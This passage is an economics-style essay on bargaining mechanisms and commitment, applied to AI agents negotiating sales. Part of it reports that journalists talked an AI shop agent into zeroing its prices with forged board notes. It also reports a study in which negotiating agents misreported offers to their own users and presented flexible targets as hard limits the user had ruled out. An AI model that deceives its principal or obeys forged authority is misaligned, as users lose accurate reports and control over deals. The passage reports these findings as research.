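Now suppose that the seller's limit *s* and the buyer's limit *b* are both private, and that each is independently and equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, with 1 standing for 100 dollars. A sale is worthwhile whenever *b* is above *s*, which happens half the time. The gap *d* = *b* − *s* has a density of 1 − *d* for positive values, so if every worthwhile sale took place, the expected gain would be the integral of *d*(1 − *d*) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6.

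A seller making an ultimatum picks the price *p* that maximises her expected gain, (*p* − *s*)(1 − *p*), which is *p* = (1 + *s*)/2. A seller with a limit of 40 dollars again asks for 70. The buyer accepts with probability (1 − *s*)/2, and when he does, their combined gain averages 3(1 − *s*)/4. Multiplying these and averaging over all values of *s* gives an expected combined gain of 1/8.

Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson studied a more even-handed procedure. Each side writes down a price without seeing the other's. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade halfway between the two, and otherwise they don't trade. If the seller asks for a little more, the sale price rises by half the increase, but a sale becomes less likely. To balance these effects, a seller who values the item at *s* asks for 2*s*/3 + 1/4, and the best reply for a buyer who values it at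 *b* is to offer 2*b*/3 + 1/12.

With these strategies, a seller with a limit of 50 dollars asks for about 58 and a buyer with a limit of 60 offers about 48, so they miss a sale that would have produced a joint gain of 10 dollars. They trade only when the buyer's limit exceeds the seller's by an amount *d* of at least 1/4. Integrating *d*(1 − *d*) from 1/4 to 1 gives an expected gain of 9/64.

| Procedure | Chance of a sale | Seller's expected gain | Buyer's expected gain | Total |
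|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every worthwhile sale takes place | 1/2 | depends on the prices | depends on the prices | 1/6 |
| Split the difference | 9/32 | 9/128 | 9/128 | 9/64 |
| Seller's ultimatum | 1/4 | 1/12 | 1/24 | 1/8 |
| An outsider fixes the price at 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/8 |

Splitting the difference achieves about 84% of the possible gain, and the ultimatum achieves 75%. The seller still prefers the ultimatum because she gets 1/12 instead of 9/128, or about 8.30 dollars instead of 7, but the buyer loses more than the seller gains.

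### What no bargaining procedure can achieve

No other procedure would do better than splitting the difference in this example. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved this as part of a more general result. They assumed that the two limits are independent, that each side knows only its own, and that each limit could fall anywhere within a range, with the two ranges overlapping. Under those conditions, no bargaining procedure has an equilibrium that meets all of these requirements:

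- The two sides trade whenever the buyer's limit is above the seller's, and never when it is below.
- Neither side expects to lose by taking part, whatever its limit.
- Nobody outside the deal contributes money.

The proof uses the revelation principle to cover every possible procedure. For any equilibrium of any bargaining game, a mediator could privately ask both sides for their limits, work out how each would have played, and carry out the result. Neither side would gain by lying to the mediator, because it could then also have gained by playing differently in the original game, which is impossible in equilibrium. It is therefore enough to study mediators to whom both sides tell the truth.

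Suppose such a mediator wants every worthwhile sale to happen. The mediator charges the buyer the seller's limit, so the buyer's report doesn't affect his price and he has no reason to understate his limit. For the same reason, the mediator pays the seller the buyer's limit. Both sides tell the truth, but each sale costs the mediator *b* − *s*, which is the entire surplus. This subsidy averages 1/6 over all meetings, and Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no smaller subsidy would be enough.

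A more skilful agent can't escape this result, because each side profits from hiding its limit. But the result doesn't cover every case. If everyone knows that the seller would accept 50 dollars and the buyer would pay 60, a price of 55 always works. Myerson and Satterthwaite also gave an example in which the seller's limit is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. A price of 2 allows every worthwhile sale in that example, even though the ranges overlap.

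They also considered a broker who controls the channel between the two sides and wants to maximise its own profit. In the uniform example, the broker allows a sale only when the buyer's limit exceeds the seller's by at least 1/2. The total gain falls to 1/12, and the broker takes half of it. A marketplace that supplied agents to both buyers and sellers could be in a similar position if those buyers and sellers had nowhere else to trade.

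A practical drawback of splitting the difference is that the formulas for the two sides' offers are right only if each side knows how the other's limit is distributed and expects the other to use the matching formula. If an outsider instead fixes a price of 50 dollars in advance, the seller says whether she would take it and the buyer says whether he would pay it. Honesty is then a dominant strategy for each, meaning it is best whatever the other does.

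Hagerty and Rogerson (1987), in *Robust Trading Mechanisms*, showed that posted prices are essentially the only procedures that give both sides a dominant strategy. This helps agents that have trouble telling a bluff from a real limit, because they only have to accept or refuse a fixed price. The other side also can't talk them into a worse one.

Hagerty and Rogerson's result applies only when the seller receives everything the buyer pays. If some of the money can go elsewhere, Schwartz and Wen (2018), in *Robust Trading Mechanisms with Budget Surplus and Partial Trade*, found a procedure that yields more total gain than any posted price. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, showed that a well-chosen fixed price loses at most half of the possible gain when the median seller's limit is below the median buyer's. In the uniform example, where the two medians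 are equal, a price of 1/2 loses a quarter of the possible gain.

### Will cheap haggling replace posted prices?

Posted prices also save effort. Riley and Zeckhauser noted that without them, a department store would have to teach every salesperson which discounts to allow and how to judge customers, and it would have to watch for staff who collude with buyers.

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity*, expect AI agents to greatly reduce such transaction costs. An agent is limited mainly by computing power rather than time, so it can bargain with many sellers at once and start months before its principal needs a deal. If there are also reliable ways to check an agent's identity and reputation, it could become worth negotiating over purchases that are now too small. A shop could also give its agent a discount policy too detailed to teach to all its staff.

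Lower bargaining costs remove one reason for posted prices but don't weaken Riley and Zeckhauser's argument, which already assumes that buyers can haggle for free. Other models of a single seller reach different conclusions. Selcuk and Gokpinar cite a 1995 model by Ruqu Wang in which the seller prefers bargaining if it costs no more than posting a price.

When sellers compete, customers can choose between shops with fixed prices and shops that haggle. In *Fixed vs. Flexible Pricing in a Competitive Market*, Selcuk and Gokpinar (2018) modelled many sellers with one item each. Every seller ends up with a fixed price if customers dislike haggling, but fixed and flexible prices coexist if customers don't mind it. Flexible sellers set higher list prices because they expect to give discounts, so customers who never haggle avoid those sellers.

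An agent that takes over the unpleasant part of haggling would move a market from the first situation towards the second. This supports the forecast of more haggling, but it also suggests that some of the discounts agents win would come off prices that sellers had raised because they expected haggling.

*Why Fixed-Price Policy Prevails* (Selcuk and Gokpinar, 2023) went further and assumed that bargaining costs nothing. Sellers still chose fixed prices in most cases. Customers who dislike risk prefer a shop where they know the price in advance, so sellers who compete for them all commit to fixed prices. With customers who are neutral towards risk, the two kinds of pricing can coexist, but haggled prices approach the fixed price as it becomes easier to find another trading partner. If both sides could soon trade the same bicycle elsewhere for 70 dollars, the buyer won't pay 80 and the seller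 won't take 60. This is true whether the two sides bargain by Nash's rule or by alternating offers.

In their model, haggling makes a noticeable difference only when customers are risk-neutral, finding another partner is slow or costly, and competition is moderate. Agents that search quickly would make it less common for finding another partner to be slow or costly. So although agents make haggling easier, they could also make it pointless for standard goods with many sellers, where an agent would exchange 50 messages and arrive at roughly the posted price. Haggling is more likely to spread for used goods, apartments and supply contracts, because each deal differs from the next and a good alternative can be hard to find.

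Selcuk and Gokpinar assume that sellers can stick to a posted price at no cost, an assumption the Coase conjecture calls into question. Agents could also help sellers hold to their prices. A human salesperson may give in to a persistent customer, but a shop can program its agent to have no power to give discounts. If buyers' agents share what they learn, one discount could lead to many requests for the same terms, and the shop could truthfully say that it would have to offer everyone the same discount. A person selling one bicycle has no reputation with future buyers to protect, so she would need another way to convince buyers that her agent cannot give in.

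Both haggling and posted prices would become less common if sellers knew what buyers would pay. Shahidi and colleagues point out that agents will know a lot about their principals' preferences. If that information reaches sellers, they can set a separate price for each customer, though buyers' agents may withhold some of it. A bicycle seller who learned every buyer's limit would give each one an ultimatum just below it. Every worthwhile sale would go through, and the expected surplus would rise from $22.50 to $30. But the buyer's expected gain would fall from $7.50 to almost nothing, because he would no longer be protected by a single price for everyone.

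## How instructions given to an agent can bind it

A bicycle seller who might accept 70 dollars if she negotiated herself can gain by sending an agent that has no power to accept less than 90. This is called strategic delegation, and it works only if the buyer knows the agent's limit and believes that nobody will change it.

### A tough agent and a weak one

In *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, Koçkesen and Ok (2002) work through a small ultimatum game that matches the bicycle example if their dollar amounts are multiplied by ten. The seller can ask for 90 dollars, which gives her a gain of 50 and the buyer a gain of 10, or for 50 dollars, which reverses the gains. If she deals directly with the buyer, she asks for 90, because he will accept a gain of 10 rather than get nothing.

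Now suppose the buyer can hire an agent at a total cost of 5 dollars. A weak contract pays the agent for accepting either price. A tough contract pays the agent only for accepting 50 or refusing 90. If the seller can see that the agent has a tough contract, she asks for 50, so the agent never has to refuse an offer, and the buyer gains 45 after paying the agent.

Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991), in *Observable Contracts*, proved a much broader result for games in which the players use agents and everyone knows the agents' contracts. Any Pareto optimal outcome can become the only subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game between the agents. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no change could make one player better off without making another worse off. In their example, two competing firms each choose how much to produce. Such firms normally produce more than is good for their joint profit, but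 public contracts with their managers could hold output down.

So visible mandates can support restraint as well as toughness, but they don't settle how the two sides divide the gains. Every price between 40 and 100 dollars is Pareto optimal for the bicycle, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a price of 70 dollars rather than 95.

### When the other side cannot see the mandate

Principals usually keep their agents' instructions private. *Game-Playing Agents* (Katz, 1991) found that under certain conditions a hidden contract cannot commit an agent, and the Nash equilibrium outcomes are the same with agents as without them. Suppose the buyer plans to pay up to 70 dollars. If the seller secretly tells her agent to insist on 90, she loses the sale, because the buyer doesn't know about the instruction and so doesn't change his plan. Her best secret instruction is to accept 70, which is what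 she would have done in person.

Katz's conditions are that the principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort, and that everyone knows some contract would solve the usual problems of motivating an agent. He thought these conditions typically fail. A firm may have to pay its salespeople in a particular way to make them work hard or to shield them from risk, and those terms can make them tougher bargainers as a side effect. A software agent doesn't need to be rewarded for effort or protected from risk, so this exception probably matters less for AI.

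Koçkesen and Ok found another exception, when the seller can see that she faces an agent but can't see its contract. If she thinks the agent is tough with probability *q*, she expects to gain 50 × (1 − *q*) dollars by asking for 90, and she gains 10 for certain by asking for 50. She therefore asks for 50 if *q* is at least 4/5. In some equilibria *q* is that high, and the buyer hires a tough agent. In others she would assume any agent was weak, so the buyer doesn't hire one.

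Koçkesen and Ok think equilibria in which the buyer hires no agent are unreasonable. A buyer who pays $5 for a weak agent gains only $5, when he could have gained $10 by bargaining himself. A seller who faces an agent should therefore conclude that it is tough.

This inference depends on agents being costly and useful only as a commitment. An AI agent can cost a buyer very little per negotiation and saves the buyer time, so the buyer has good reason to send even a weak one, and the seller learns little from its presence.

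Proposers can instead expect a human delegate to be more willing to accept tough offers. In the ultimatum game reported in *Strategic Delegation* (Fershtman and Gneezy, 2001), either side could act through a delegate. When responders used delegates whose terms the proposers couldn't observe, the responders' share fell because proposers had this expectation. Proposers who used delegates received a larger share, even though the delegates gave them no added commitment.

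Hidden delegation can still benefit the principal in some settings. According to *Unobserved Delegation* (Fershtman and Kalai, 1997), its value depends on whether the principal instructs the agent directly or influences it through pay, whether the game repeats, and how likely the other side is to observe the terms. A prompt is a direct instruction. A shop's agent repeats the same kind of sale thousands of times, so buyers could learn how firm it is by sharing their experiences. The bicycle seller's agent makes only one sale, so buyers have no earlier sales to learn from.

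### Changing the mandate in secret

A buyer who has read the seller's mandate to her agent may still doubt it, because if he refuses to pay 90 dollars, she can secretly tell the agent to accept 70. In *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, an agent serves as a commitment device when its instruction is irreversible. An ordinary prompt doesn't meet that condition because the seller can change it.

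*Competing Vertical Structures* (Caillaud, Jullien and Picard, 1995) models principals who publicly announce their agents' contracts but can always renegotiate them in secret. The announcements still commit the principals in some games. Whether they do depends partly on strategic complementarity, meaning that when one agent does more of something, the other wants to do more of it too, and partly on how the other side's actions directly affect each principal.

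Delays in renegotiation can also protect a commitment. In *Delegated Bargaining and Renegotiation*, Bester and Sákovics considered a seller whose intermediary can interrupt talks with the buyer to renegotiate its contract with the seller. Because renegotiating takes time, delegation keeps some of its commitment effect, and the seller always gains from delegating if the players are patient enough.

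Binding instructions help an agent resist pressure to make concessions, but this protection is weaker for AI agents because rewriting a prompt takes seconds. A company is better protected if it needs three days to approve a change in its agent's price range. Faster approvals would make the company easier to pressure into concessions.

### Toughening an agent's patience or its price limits

A principal can make a mandate tougher by telling the agent to act as though it were more patient, or by giving it a stricter price limit. The two instructions have very different effects when both sides use them.

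Suppose the bicycle's seller and buyer both have a real patience of 0.8 per round. By Rubinstein's formula, the seller opens at about 73.30 dollars. If she tells her agent to act with a patience of 0.99 and the buyer's agent knows this, her price rises to about 97.70. If the buyer then also gives his agent a patience of 0.99, the price drops to about 70.15. The two exaggerations nearly cancel out, and the agents still reach a deal in the first round.

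Price limits use up the room for a deal. Suppose the agents split the difference between their limits, and that the seller sets her floor *a* dollars above her true 40 while the buyer sets his ceiling *b* dollars below his true 100. The price is then

70 + (*a* − *b*)/2,

as long as *a* + *b* is no more than 60. Each dollar of exaggeration moves the price by 50 cents and removes a whole dollar from the range of acceptable prices. A floor of 80 gets the seller a price of 90 from an honest buyer, but no deal against a ceiling of 60.

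Pretending to be patient also has a cost if the other side doesn't give in at once, because the seller's real patience is still 0.8. If her agent gets 97.70 dollars after holding out for two extra rounds, the deal is worth about 37 dollars to her at the start, compared with 33 for selling immediately at 73.30. After three extra rounds, it is worth about 30. Two agents with hidden, exaggerated patience could each wait for the other to concede until most of the real gain was gone.

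### Nine models against an equilibrium benchmark

Liang and Xu varied the patience in agents' prompts and compared the results with equilibrium predictions. Their 9,840 negotiations used nine models, three from each of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, at different levels of capability. The seller's firm could make an item for 30 dollars, and the buyer's firm could resell it for 60. Demand was equally likely to average 80 items or 40, and only the buyer's agent knew which. The agents took turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and both sides got nothing if they failed to agree.

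The benchmark is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side updates its beliefs rationally as offers come in and chooses the best strategy given those beliefs. Bargainers in this equilibrium settle within two rounds, and after 1.25 rounds on average.

In the main set of 2,160 negotiations, each model bargained with a copy of itself. The agents reached a deal in 98.9% of cases and captured 95.4% of the possible surplus before discounting for delay. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, and this delay removed another 21% to 34% of the surplus, depending on the discount factors in their prompts. A round between software agents takes seconds, so these figures show how much surplus would be lost if delay mattered and don't estimate firms' actual losses.

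The high agreement rate doesn't show how agents would fare with inflated limits. The only limit in these prompts was a rule against accepting a loss, and every negotiation had a surplus to divide.

The most capable models took 3.25 rounds, compared with 2.75 for the least capable, but captured 98.9% of the possible surplus, compared with 91.0%. They also used delay to their advantage. When GPT-5.2 sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini, the talks lasted 0.43 rounds longer than when the roles were reversed, and the seller's average profit was $931 instead of $680.

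The providers' models differed more in how they divided the surplus. When copies of the same model bargained with each other, buyers received an average of 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. Liang and Xu then had the three providers' best models bargain against each other.

| Model | Buyer's share against a copy of itself | Its share when buying from the other two | Its share when selling to the other two |
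|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 55% | 43% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 54% | 67% | 48% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91% | about 60% | 27% |

Gemini opened by claiming between 82% and 92% of the surplus. When selling, Qwen tended to respond passively with offers based on its costs plus a margin. Qwen did well as a buyer against itself largely because it bargained so weakly as a seller.

Newer models have since replaced these, and the exact shares will have changed. But if providers continue to differ in this way, a buyer who recognises the seller's model will know something about how firmly it bargains, even without seeing its prompt. That could restore some of the commitment power that hidden mandates lack under Katz's argument, or reveal a weakness that the principal didn't choose.

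### How much does announced patience explain?

Patience shifted the division of the surplus in the direction Rubinstein's model predicts, but by less. When the buyer's patience was set to 0.4 and the seller's to 0.9, the buyer received 40% of the surplus, compared with about 13% in equilibrium. When the settings were reversed, the buyer received 71%, compared with about 91% in equilibrium. All nine models divided the surplus more evenly than the theory predicts.

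Liang and Xu analysed how patience, the model's capability, the buyer's level of demand and who made the first offer related to the division. Together these factors explained only 15.4% of the total variance. Patience accounted for 90% of that, or 13.8% of the total. The analysis left out the provider, even though the providers' averages ranged from 40% to 70%.

The result may also depend on both agents knowing how patient each side is, because each prompt gave them this information. A buyer's agent that didn't know the seller's patience would have to infer it from her offers, and might mistake it for a bluff.

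Liang and Xu didn't test undisclosed patience. In Anthropic's Project Deal, private instructions to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on prices, which is consistent with Katz's argument. But an instruction to be aggressive is much vaguer than a number in a profit formula, and an agent may not act on it. Hiding one side's patience setting from the other would help tell these explanations apart.

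The principal's best setting was not always the most patient one. Liang and Xu compared settings of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 while keeping the other side at 0.9, and measured the payoffs at the principal's real patience. When that was 0.7, seven of the nine models did best as sellers with a setting of 0.9. As buyers, three did best at 0.9, four at 0.7 and two at 0.4. When the real patience was 0.9, all nine models did best as sellers with an honest setting, while five did better as buyers with a lower one. (No setting was above 0.9, so a principal with that patience had no way to exaggerate.)

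A seller who loses a moderate amount by waiting therefore has some reason to overstate her patience, but a buyer should test the model before overstating his. These comparisons kept the other side's setting fixed, so they don't show how agents behave when both principals exaggerate.

### Limits in a prompt and limits in code

A price floor in a prompt binds an agent only until someone talks the agent out of it. Anthropic learned this when it let an AI agent called Claudius run a shop in the newsroom of *The Wall Street Journal*. According to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), nearly 70 journalists dealt with the agent over Slack and twice got it to cut every price to zero. The first time, they persuaded it to embrace its "communist roots". The second time, they used forged notes of a board meeting that had supposedly suspended the authority of the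 AI system supervising Claudius. The shop gave away items including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, and ended up more than $1,000 in the red.

To deal with the forged notes, Claudius needed a reliable way to tell an instruction from its principal apart from a customer's message about one. Better judgement about prices won't fix that problem. Newer models may be harder to fool, but customers who lose nothing when an attempt fails can keep trying.

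Weaker models can also break a limit without anyone tricking them. Nearly all of the loss-making contracts in Liang and Xu's experiment came from the two models that don't reason before they answer, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, which agreed to such contracts in 36% and 20% of negotiations. Gemini-2.5-Flash, which was in the same capability tier but does reason, did so in 2.9%. Most of the errors came from buyers' agents that agreed to pay more than they could expect to earn from resale.

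If code in the marketplace's checkout system rejects any sale of the bicycle below 90 dollars, a customer might still persuade the agent to promise a price of zero, but the sale wouldn't go through.

A price limit in an agent's instructions binds the agent but not the principal, who can change it. A marketplace could turn a seller's floor into a commitment to the buyer by displaying it and locking it for a week. But if both sides can lock in exaggerated limits, they may end up with a seller's floor of 80 and a buyer's ceiling of 60 that neither can change. Agents that can read each other's programs might avoid this by making each agent's terms depend on the other's.

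Principals can also use hard limits to restrain their own agents, rather than to influence the other side. *Delegated Contracting* (Thereze and Vaidya, 2026) studies an organisation that buys from a supplier through one of its own divisions. The division knows more than the organisation about how useful the purchase is, but it spends too freely. Under some assumptions about the supplier's costs, the organisation does best to set a maximum price for each quantity and let the division offer anything below it.

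An AI agent that is too eager to close deals creates a similar problem. A coded limit at the principal's true reservation price prevents the worst deals and leaves the agent free to find better ones. This limit lacks the bargaining advantage of a tough mandate, but it doesn't cause deadlock.

### When the user stays involved

Many agents consult their principals while they bargain, so the mandate can change during the talks. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect of consultation in 11,200 runs of seven negotiation games with eight models. In some runs, the agent received its user's preferences in the prompt and bargained alone. In others, it had to learn them from the user through a private channel, could ask for advice during the talks, and needed the user's consent to the final deal. A language model played the user.

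Agents with a user earned 13.7% more on average. The gain was about 36% in a game of haggling over one item and 26% in an ultimatum game. It was not significant in two games where the sides divided several kinds of items they valued differently and finding good trades mattered as well as toughness. In six of the seven games, agents with a user also made smaller concessions. They averaged 5.0 offers, compared with 2.9 for agents without a user.

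They also presented a user's flexible preference as a fixed limit more often, in 17.35% of runs compared with 2.92% without a user. One user described a figure as "a strong target, not a hard minimum" and asked the agent not to invent a stricter limit. The agent still told the other side that the figure was "non-negotiable", in effect issuing an ultimatum that the user had ruled out.

Citing a limit had almost no relation to payouts, with a typical correlation of 0.08. That fits the theory of hidden mandates, since the other agent could not check whether the limit was real.

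The gain in payouts seems to come from what the user contributes. The gain disappeared when the user only sent stock replies such as "I'll leave it to you". When the user took part in the opening consultation and then sent stock replies, the gain was 7.0%, about half of the full effect. The rest may come from later advice, or from the user's power to reject a deal.

When agents had a user to report to, they also misled or wrongly pressured that user in 14.3% of runs, for example by misreporting the other side's offer. The rate ranged from 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and it averaged 8.6% even when the user sent only stock replies. Requiring the user to approve the deal is a weaker safeguard if the agent may have misreported the alternatives. Real users might question their agents more or less closely than these simulated users did.

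### Advisers, coaches and delegates

People who can choose how much control to give up tend to keep most of it. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each person had their own private values for the colours. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same AI system. An adviser suggested moves that the player could change, a coach commented on the player's own plans, and a delegate made moves that the player could not veto. Players decided at each turn whether to use the help.

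Afterwards, 44% said they would choose the adviser for another game, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach, while 21% wanted no AI help. One participant who liked the adviser said, "I also like that I still have full control."

The delegate may have improved results. Groups with access to it achieved about 8 percentage points more of the maximum possible surplus than groups without AI in an earlier experiment, while access to the adviser or the coach made little difference. But the improvement was no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons raised the *p*-value from 0.033 to 0.10.

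Zhu and colleagues explain the pattern by a "human filter", meaning that players often changed or ignored the AI's suggestions and went back to cautious trades, such as swapping one chip for one. In games with the adviser, accepted trades that began with an AI proposal produced an average joint gain of 3.20, compared with 2.68 for trades that people proposed themselves. Time pressure probably added to the filtering, since players had 60 seconds per turn and the AI took more than 10 of them to respond.

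The delegate's proposals helped by creating larger joint gains, so this experiment provides little evidence about whether delegates would also hold out for a larger share. It suggests, however, that many people would be reluctant to give an agent a mandate they couldn't revoke. A bicycle seller who wants to approve every offer can still accept 70 dollars after her agent has insisted on 90, so a buyer who knows this has good reason to keep haggling.

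## What happens when both sides refuse to move

If a seller's agent cannot accept less than 90 dollars for a bicycle and a buyer's agent cannot pay more than 55, they will not trade, even if each principal chose a sensible limit given what they expected of the other. How often this happens depends on how well each side can predict the other and whether either side can back down after committing.

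### The Nash demand game

In 1953, three years after he published his product rule, Nash described a simple game in which neither side can retreat. The seller and the buyer each demand a share of the 60 dollars at the same time. If the demands add up to 60 dollars or less, each side gets what it asked for, and otherwise both get nothing.

Almost any division is an equilibrium of this game, just as any price between 40 and 100 dollars was when both sides insisted on it. If the seller demands 45 dollars and the buyer 15, for example, neither can do better, because asking for less would get them less and asking for more would get them nothing. It is even an equilibrium for both to demand all 60 dollars, because neither can gain by asking for less while the other demands everything.

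Crawford (2013), in *Behavioural Economics*, argues that the demand game also describes much longer negotiations. If neither side loses much by waiting until a deadline, all that matters about a side's strategy is the lowest share it will accept by then. For an agent with a coded price limit, that limit sets the lowest share. Two principals who set such limits without seeing each other's are therefore playing something close to the demand game, however many messages their agents exchange.

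Nash narrowed down the equilibria by making it slightly uncertain which demands are compatible, so that the risk of a clash rises smoothly with the total demanded. Suppose the seller is asking for 40 dollars and the buyer for 20. An extra dollar adds the same risk whoever asks for it, but the seller would lose twice as much in a clash. If the extra dollar is just barely too risky for her, it is still worth the risk for him, so he asks for more. Only equal demands are stable, which is also the split given by Nash's product rule here. Rasmusen's more recent bargaining model uses the same intuition that the side with the bigger share loses more from a breakdown and so has less reason to be tough.

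People don't always agree on an equal split, even when they know exactly what they are dividing. Crawford describes experiments by Alvin Roth and colleagues in which two people had until a deadline to divide 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gave its holder a 1% chance of a prize, typically 5 dollars for one person and 20 for the other. When each knew only their own prize, almost all pairs agreed on 50 tickets each. When both knew both prizes, giving 80 tickets to the person with the smaller prize also looked fair, because each person's expected winnings were then 4 dollars. In that case, the number of tickets that person got in agreements averaged about halfway between 50 and 80.

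Between 8% and 33% of negotiations in these experiments ended without a deal. Failures were most common when both people knew enough to argue for more than one fair division, or when they weren't sure what the other knew.

### Commit to 48 dollars or stay flexible

In the demand game, both sides have to commit. Suppose instead that each side chooses, without seeing the other's choice, either to commit to taking 48 dollars of the 60-dollar surplus or to stay flexible. A committed seller insists on a price of 88, and a committed buyer on a price of 52. If both sides stay flexible, they split the surplus evenly, and if only one commits, the other gets the remaining 12 dollars.

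| | Buyer stays flexible | Buyer commits |
|---|---|---|
| Seller stays flexible | Seller 30, buyer 30 | Seller 12, buyer 48 |
| Seller commits | Seller 48, buyer 12 | Both get nothing |

Neither both sides staying flexible nor both committing is an equilibrium. If both stay flexible, either could raise its gain from 30 dollars to 48 by committing, and if both commit, either could get 12 dollars by giving up its commitment.

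If only the seller commits, neither side wants to change. The seller's payoff would fall from 48 to 30 if she became flexible, and the buyer's would fall from 12 to zero if he also committed. It is also an equilibrium for only the buyer to commit. Both equilibria avoid deadlock, but the two sides need some way to know which of them is supposed to give in.

There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which both sides choose at random with the same probabilities. Let *q* be the chance that the other side commits. Committing then gains 48 × (1 − *q*) dollars on average, and staying flexible gains 12*q* + 30 × (1 − *q*). A side will randomise only if the two are equal:

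48 − 48*q* = 30 − 18*q*, so *q* = 0.6.

Each side commits with probability 0.6, so both commit and deadlock 36% of the time. Each side's expected gain is 48 × 0.4, or $19.20, compared with $30 if both were flexible. The same results would occur without anyone choosing at random if 60% of sellers and 60% of buyers on a large marketplace committed and nobody could tell in advance who had.

Deadlock is more likely when committed sides demand more. If a committed side insists on *D* dollars instead of 48, the same calculation gives *q* = (*D* − 30)/30 as the probability that each side commits. At 36 dollars, each side commits a fifth of the time and deadlock occurs in 4% of cases, compared with 64% at 54 dollars.

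### When a commitment may turn out to be weak

Principals can often rewrite a mandate, so a commitment may not hold when tested. *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (Crawford, 1982) models this situation. The two sides decide whether to commit, and to what share, before they know how much they would lose by backing down. If their demands clash, each side privately learns how much it would lose, then decides whether to hold out or back down.

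Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, analyzes a simplified version that also applies to the bicycle example. For each side, backing down is either free or costs more than the entire surplus, in which case that side keeps to its demand. If only one side backs down, it gets what the other's demand leaves. If both back down, each gets what the other had offered plus half of whatever remains.

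Suppose each side has a 20% chance of being stuck, and the buyer asks for an even split, 30 dollars each. If the seller asks for 36, both are stuck 4% of the time and she gets nothing. She gets 36 when only she is stuck, 30 when only he is, and 33 when both are free to back down. Her average is about 31.70, more than she would get by asking for 30. The same reasoning applies to the buyer. In one equilibrium both ask for 36, and each expects to gain 28.80, less than if neither had exaggerated.

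If the chance of being stuck is 80%, the seller would get only about $11.90 by asking for $36 against a demand of $30, so the even split is stable. Crawford's result is similar in that equilibria without deadlock typically exist when high costs of backing down are likely. If high costs are unlikely enough, every equilibrium carries some risk of deadlock. In Dutta's version, that risk is present in every equilibrium whenever the chance of being stuck is below one half. When commitments are weak, both sides are tempted to exaggerate their demands because each expects the other to be able to give way.

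Strong commitments don't guarantee a deal. When each side has an 80% chance of being stuck with its demand, in one equilibrium both ask for $54 and end in deadlock 64% of the time.

These results depend on what the two sides know about the costs. Dutta also considers a cost that can take any value in a range and is the same for both sides, who learn its value with almost no error before deciding whether to back down. Deadlock then disappears. A greedier demand leaves the other side less to gain by conceding and so makes it more likely to hold out, which discourages exaggeration. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, note that theories in which both sides know the costs from the start also predict efficient deals, with commitment typically affecting only who gets how much. A marketplace that charged both sides the same published fee for changing a locked price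 would come closer to these cases than one where each principal could privately overrule its agent.

### When commitment itself costs something

*Disagreement and Authority* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2007) reached a bleaker conclusion by assuming that an irrevocable commitment has a small cost. That cost mainly discourages moderate commitments.

Suppose the two sides are dividing 60 dollars, a commitment costs 1 dollar, and each side has committed to taking 30. The seller can save the dollar by staying flexible, because the buyer's commitment leaves her 30 anyway. But if she is flexible, the buyer would do better to commit to taking all 60, so the even split is not an equilibrium. The only two equilibria in pure strategies are one in which the seller commits and takes everything and one in which the buyer does.

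In the symmetric equilibrium, each side commits to taking everything with probability *q* and otherwise stays flexible. Committing gains 60 × (1 − *q*) − 1 dollars on average, and staying flexible gains 30 × (1 − *q*). These are equal when *q* is 29/30, so deadlock occurs 93% of the time and each side expects to gain 1 dollar. If committing cost 10 cents instead of 1 dollar, deadlock would occur more than 99% of the time. Ellingsen and Miettinen conclude that the only workable alternative to costly conflict is a very unequal relationship in which one side has authority over the other.

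In a 2008 article, they also studied commitments that sometimes fail. According to Dutta, both sides in that model demand as much as possible, and there is always some chance of disagreement. Suppose each commitment on the bicycle has an 80% chance of holding. If the buyer has committed to demanding everything, the seller gains 10.80 dollars on average by doing the same, before the cost of committing, and only 6 by staying flexible. If he is flexible, she gains 54 by committing and 30 by staying flexible. She should therefore commit in either case, and so should he. There is a 64% chance that both commitments hold and they make no deal.

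Dutta objects that in this model, a side whose commitment fails must back down whatever the other side does. In Crawford's model, a side can choose whether to back down, and it would rather hold out if it sees the other giving way.

People with the power to commit have done much better than these models predict. In Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment, two people divided 12 euros, and both could bind themselves to a minimum share before one of them, the proposer, made a final offer. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. A proposer who expects to make the final offer gains nothing by committing, so in theory the responder could commit to 10 euros and get it. Instead, both sides tended to commit to about half. In later rounds they lost almost none of the surplus, while people playing an ordinary ultimatum game in the same experiment still lost a significant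 part.

A shared idea of fairness can therefore lead both sides to bind themselves to compatible demands. It may work less well when two different divisions look fair, as they did with Roth's lottery tickets.

### A few stubborn bargainers and many imitators

A refusal to move can also delay a deal without preventing it. Dekel (1990), in *Simultaneous Offers and the Inefficiency of Bargaining*, found that costly delay can arise when principals bargain through agents whose flexibility is restricted. The best-known model of such delay is in Abreu and Gul's *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000). In it, a small fraction *z* of bargainers on each side are truly stubborn. They always demand a fixed share *a* of the surplus and accept nothing less. The rest are rational but can pretend to be stubborn.

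Suppose the buyer and seller each demand 48 of the 60 dollars, so *a* is 0.8. A rational party on either side could accept the 12 dollars that the other's demand leaves, or wait in the hope that the other is bluffing and will give in first.

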